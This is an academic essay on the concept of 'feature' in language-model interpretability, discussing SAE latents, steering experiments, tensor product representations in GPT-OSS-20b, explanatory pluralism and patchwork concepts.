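Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the category more ambitiously in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that language models have the internal organisation needed for something like understanding, at three levels. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing. It understands the state of the world if it also connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has principled understanding if it finds a rule that replaces a collection of memorised facts. The first level consists in having features, and the second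 builds on it.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It is active on descriptions of the bridge in many languages and on pictures of it. It activates most strongly only when the bridge is present, so it isn't for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers fixed the latent at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the latent much as people use a concept, to recognise one thing under many descriptions.

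They describe features as directions, but this argument doesn't depend on the format. A curve or region with the same inputs and effects would connect the descriptions equally well. The functional category therefore helps explain an ability, as Weiskopf thinks "concept" does in psychology. The steering experiment is weaker evidence about normal use, since the model never produces a latent at ten times its maximum on its own. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models run such mechanisms alongside cruder ones, such as memorised sequences of words, so finding the latent doesn't show that any particular answer about the bridge depended on it.

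An eliminativist will object that a functional kind supports too few generalisations. If we learn that an untested vehicle plays the role of a feature, we can infer that it carries a content and affects the output, but those properties already define the category. Khalidi, a philosopher of cognitive science, offers a possible reply. He regards cognitive kinds as "nodes in causal networks", so a kind depends on its place among causes and effects. Things made in different ways could share that place, and researchers could still make discoveries about it. The reported link between a feature's connections and its power to steer a model may be one such discovery, if it holds for every format. Until someone tests this across formats, the functional view explains some abilities but gives researchers little basis for predicting the results of an edit.

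Iwan Williams gives another reason to define a category by its role. Some argue that concepts need a language-like format because people can combine ideas about anything. A map can show where the town hall is but not that the mayor is dishonest, whereas a sentence can express either. In *Concepts and Representational Format*, Williams (2021) argues that concepts can nevertheless occur in mental maps or diagrams. More recently, at the symposium *Format and structure of non-linguistic thought* (Hochmann, Kazanina and Williams, 2026), he argued that several special-purpose systems could share a concept. The same concept of the town hall might appear in a map of the city and in a diagram of who works for whom. No single system could represent everything, but together they might cover a wide range of subjects.

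The other speakers at the symposium disagreed about format. Hochmann argued that young infants represent relations in a map-like way and acquire language-like representations only when they learn words for relations. Kazanina argued that cells for navigation and number in rodents already provide what a language-like format requires. They could have this dispute because they could pick out the representations without assuming a format. Interpretability researchers also need a neutral word, though "representation" would do as well as "feature".

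### Features as hybrids

If a creature uses one concept of the town hall in both a map and a diagram, something has to connect the two uses. Otherwise it has two concepts. A hybridist about features would require the same kind of connection in a network, much as Löhr counts a prototype and a theory as one concept only if memory links them in the right way.

We could test whether two encodings are connected by changing one and checking whether the other changes. Suppose a model represents Monday at layer 5 as a point on a ring, which it uses to count days, and at layer 20 along a separate axis, which it uses to choose the next word. A researcher rotates the point to Tuesday and changes nothing else. If the axis for Monday is still active at layer 20, the encodings are separate, and "the feature for Monday" refers to two things. If the axis for Tuesday becomes active instead, the encodings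 are connected.

But connected encodings may just be copies. The residual stream carries information from each layer to the next, so we should expect the later encoding to change when the earlier one does. If we alter a letter before photocopying it, the copy changes too, but that doesn't make the two sheets parts of one document. The influence also runs only one way, because layer 20 cannot affect layer 5 while the model processes the same token.

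The hybridist can answer with two more experiments:

- *Delete the ring after the axis has formed.* If the model does everything as well as before, the axis was a sufficient copy. If the model can still name Monday but can no longer count forward from it, the two encodings do different jobs.
- *Create a conflict.* Set the ring to Tuesday and hold the axis at Monday for one layer. If later layers bring the two back into agreement, as one half of a mouse's brain can restore a plan in the other, the model is treating them as one unit. If it counts from Tuesday while naming Monday, nothing is coordinating them.

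If two encodings did different jobs and agreed again after diverging, they would be more than a copy and its original. Researchers could then use one to predict what would happen to the other. This would still be a result about the feature for Monday, and would not show that features for different contents have much in common.

### Emergent symbolic structure

The closest experiment to the hybridist's first test examines how networks represent structure. A network that represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one direction per word would produce the same activation for "dogs chase cats". Symbolic systems, such as logic and programming languages, avoid this problem by combining discrete symbols in definite positions. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary networks learn to do something similar.

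They hypothesized that networks use tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 1987. Each item, or *filler*, has its own list of numbers, and so does each position, or *role*. To put a filler in a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's list by every number in the role's list. Adding the results for all the fillers gives the representation of the whole structure.

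For example, let cats be (1, 2), dogs (3, 1), the role of subject (1, 0) and the role of object (0, 1). Cats as subject is then (1, 0, 2, 0), and dogs as object is (0, 3, 0, 1). If we leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the totals are:

| Sentence | Adding the words | Adding the filler-role products |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (1, 3, 2, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (3, 1, 1, 2) |

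McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, starts with a hypothesis about the roles. They train a simple model to imitate a network's activations. The model can only add up such products and apply a linear map to the sum. They then replace the network's real activations with the imitations and check whether the network still gives the right output.

They first tried this on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each role was a letter's position counted from both ends of the list, the networks' average accuracy was at least 97 per cent in every combination of task and design. They also found the structure in seven large language models, where the activation for a full stop encoded much of the preceding sentence or list.

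The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's activations at every layer for the whole input, except for fixed text such as the instructions. On each task, its average accuracy with the best set of roles was within about 2.4 percentage points of normal.

They could also edit one part of a structure. When they subtracted the product for 3 from the activations for −2 + 3 × −4 and added the product for 8, the model usually answered −34 instead of −14. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90 per cent.

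To rule out the possibility that each combination, such as "cats as subject" or "cats as object", simply has its own direction, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when they trained the imitations. For instance, they might include sentences with "scientist" but never as the subject. In nearly all the networks, the imitations still worked for the missing combinations far more often than chance, although not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. They could not have done so if each combination had an unrelated direction. A catalogue that listed the combinations as separate features would miss the parts from which the network builds them.

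McCoy and colleagues' experiments on the traces that a word leaves in the activations of other words bear on hybrids. Editing only a word's own activations worked almost as well as editing all the traces when they replaced the word with another, but much less well when they moved it to a new role. So changing one encoding of a word's role doesn't automatically change the others. This is weak evidence against a hybrid, though, because GPT-OSS processes text from left to right. If an adjective moves from the object to the subject, the change should affect words near the start of the sentence, but the model can't pass the change back to them. The success of the local edits on word identity is also ambiguous, because the other traces may have changed to match or may have had little effect on the answer.

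McCoy and colleagues defend *limitivism*, the view that neural networks approach a symbol system without exactly becoming one. They place their results between two older positions on symbols. Eliminativists think the success of neural networks allows cognitive science to do without symbols. Implementationalists think a network can behave like a symbol system only by containing one.

Part of their evidence is that the edits worked only 90 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, since the edits would also fail sometimes if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles. A more interesting result comes from a decoder they trained to reconstruct complex sentences from the activations for full stops. It got 71 per cent of the sentences exactly right from real activations in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 per cent from DISCOVER's imitations, which it had never seen in training. McCoy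 and colleagues infer that the real activations contain a noisy version of the structure that the imitations have exactly. That is plausible, but some of what is noise to the decoder may be other information that the model uses.

A defender of features could take a similar middle position, on which separate units that each carry one content may be an idealisation that networks approximate well enough for many predictions. DISCOVER has the advantage of measuring how close the approximation is.

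### Explanatory pluralism

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that there is a correct number of latents, which they call the "One True Decomposition". Because of this assumption, researchers often treat it as a problem when a larger SAE splits one latent into several. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which of these is the real level. The opening and closing of ion channels can explain a neuron's firing, which can itself be a single step in another mechanism. Similarly, the best division of a network may depend on whether we want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

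If they are right, different divisions should work best for different tasks. A division that worked best for every task would be a good candidate for the true one.

The comparison with biology supports only part of this view. Ion channels are parts of neurons, so descriptions of both can be true at once. A large latent and the smaller ones it splits into may be related in the same way. But for the red eggs and blue cubes, the dictionary of properties and the dictionary of objects are competing descriptions at the same level. Which one explains the model better depends on what the next layer reads.

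Critics may also worry that pluralism lets researchers justify any decomposition. A researcher whose latents fail to predict the effects of steering could say that the latents serve some other aim. To prevent this, pluralists can adopt Joshi and colleagues' rule that every claim should specify the quantity that would answer the question, the interventions that would measure it, and the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart. Researchers can choose any hypothesis in that set, but the evidence counts against those outside it.

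The set can also shrink. Joshi and colleagues describe an SAE variant that learns from pairs of texts that differ in unknown ways. The method can provably recover both sentiment and topic if each sometimes changes without the other, but it cannot separate them if they always change together. In that case, it would be reasonable to accept either one feature or two. Someone who then found texts in which only the sentiment changed would have a reason to prefer two.

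McCoy and colleagues' experiments show that decompositions can fail. For recurrent networks that reversed lists, roles that counted from the end of the list worked nearly as well as roles that counted from both ends, so a researcher could use either. Roles defined by a letter's neighbours did worse, even though there were 729 of them compared with 21. Decompositions that ignored position did very badly, except for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. The right decomposition therefore depended on the task, as a pluralist would expect, but for each task some decompositions were wrong.

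### Patchwork concepts

Accepting several decompositions doesn't settle whether one word should cover them all. In *A Generalized Patchwork Approach to Scientific Concepts*, Haueis (2021) defends scientific terms with several related meanings, which he calls patchworks, against philosophers who would eliminate them. Each patch is a local use of the term, tied to a particular scale, technique, property and range of things it applies to.

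"Hardness" is one of his examples. Engineers test some materials by pressing a point into them, some by squeezing them and others by rubbing them with sand. These tests measure different properties and sometimes give conflicting results for the same piece of steel. The tests share a procedure, in which engineers find some measurable form of resistance to a mechanical force and assign values to it. The material and the engineer's purpose determine which form of resistance to measure.

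"Feature" could be a patchwork of this sort. The shared procedure would be to find a part of the activations that varies with a particular content, change it, and check that the model's behaviour changes to match. Probing a direction and rotating a point on a ring are different ways to do this.

Haueis doesn't think every patchwork is legitimate. He sets three conditions, and some current uses of "feature" would fail them:

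- The technique must be reliable. SAE latents that reappear whatever the random seed pass this test, but unstable ones don't.
- The things to which the term applies must be homogeneous. SAE latents as a group include independent axes and pieces of rings, so they are too mixed if we want to predict the effects of edits.
- The property must be significant for describing, classifying or explaining how those things behave. A direction that a probe can read but the model never uses doesn't explain the model's output.

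Novick and Haueis (2021), in *Conceptual Patchworks and Conceptual Housekeeping*, ask when a patchwork becomes too complicated. They look at two cases of "conceptual housekeeping", in which the scientists using a concept made that judgement themselves. An eliminativist could accept much of this, since she also wants researchers to stop using "feature" where it misleads. The disagreement is about whether to remove only the bad patches or the whole term. Haueis's approach has the advantage of preserving the shared procedure, which tells researchers what to look for when they meet a format nobody has described yet.

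### What should a feature claim include?

A pluralist who wants to keep the word "feature" should say which patch a claim belongs to. For a claim about a vehicle, that means specifying the model, layer, method, format, data and intervention.

McCoy and colleagues provide enough information to do this for one of their edits. If a sentence such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists" goes into GPT-OSS, they can make the model respond as if the economists were the polite ones. The content is that the adjective describes the subject, and the claim looks like this:

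| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-OSS-20b |
| Layer | All 25 layers that they analysed, at every token where their hypothesis predicts a difference |
| Method | DISCOVER, with roles that the researchers chose from the grammar of the sentences |
| Format | Products of a filler and a role, added together and passed through a linear map |
| Data | Past-tense English sentences generated by a fixed grammar, which the model had to put into the present tense |
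| Intervention | Subtract the product for the adjective in the object and add the product for the same adjective in the subject; this succeeded 98 per cent of the time |

"GPT-OSS has a feature for adjectives of the subject" would be shorter, but a reader might take it to mean one direction in one layer. Someone who acted on that would probably edit only the adjective's own activations, a kind of local edit that worked much less well. Readers can tell from the data entry that the result may not extend to ordinary prose. They can also see from the method entry that the researchers supplied the roles, so another set might also fit.

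Researchers won't always be able to fill in every row. An SAE uses directions to describe everything it finds, so the Golden Gate Bridge latent doesn't show whether Claude 3 Sonnet represents the bridge on an independent axis or as one point in a larger arrangement of landmarks. The format entry for that claim should be "not tested".
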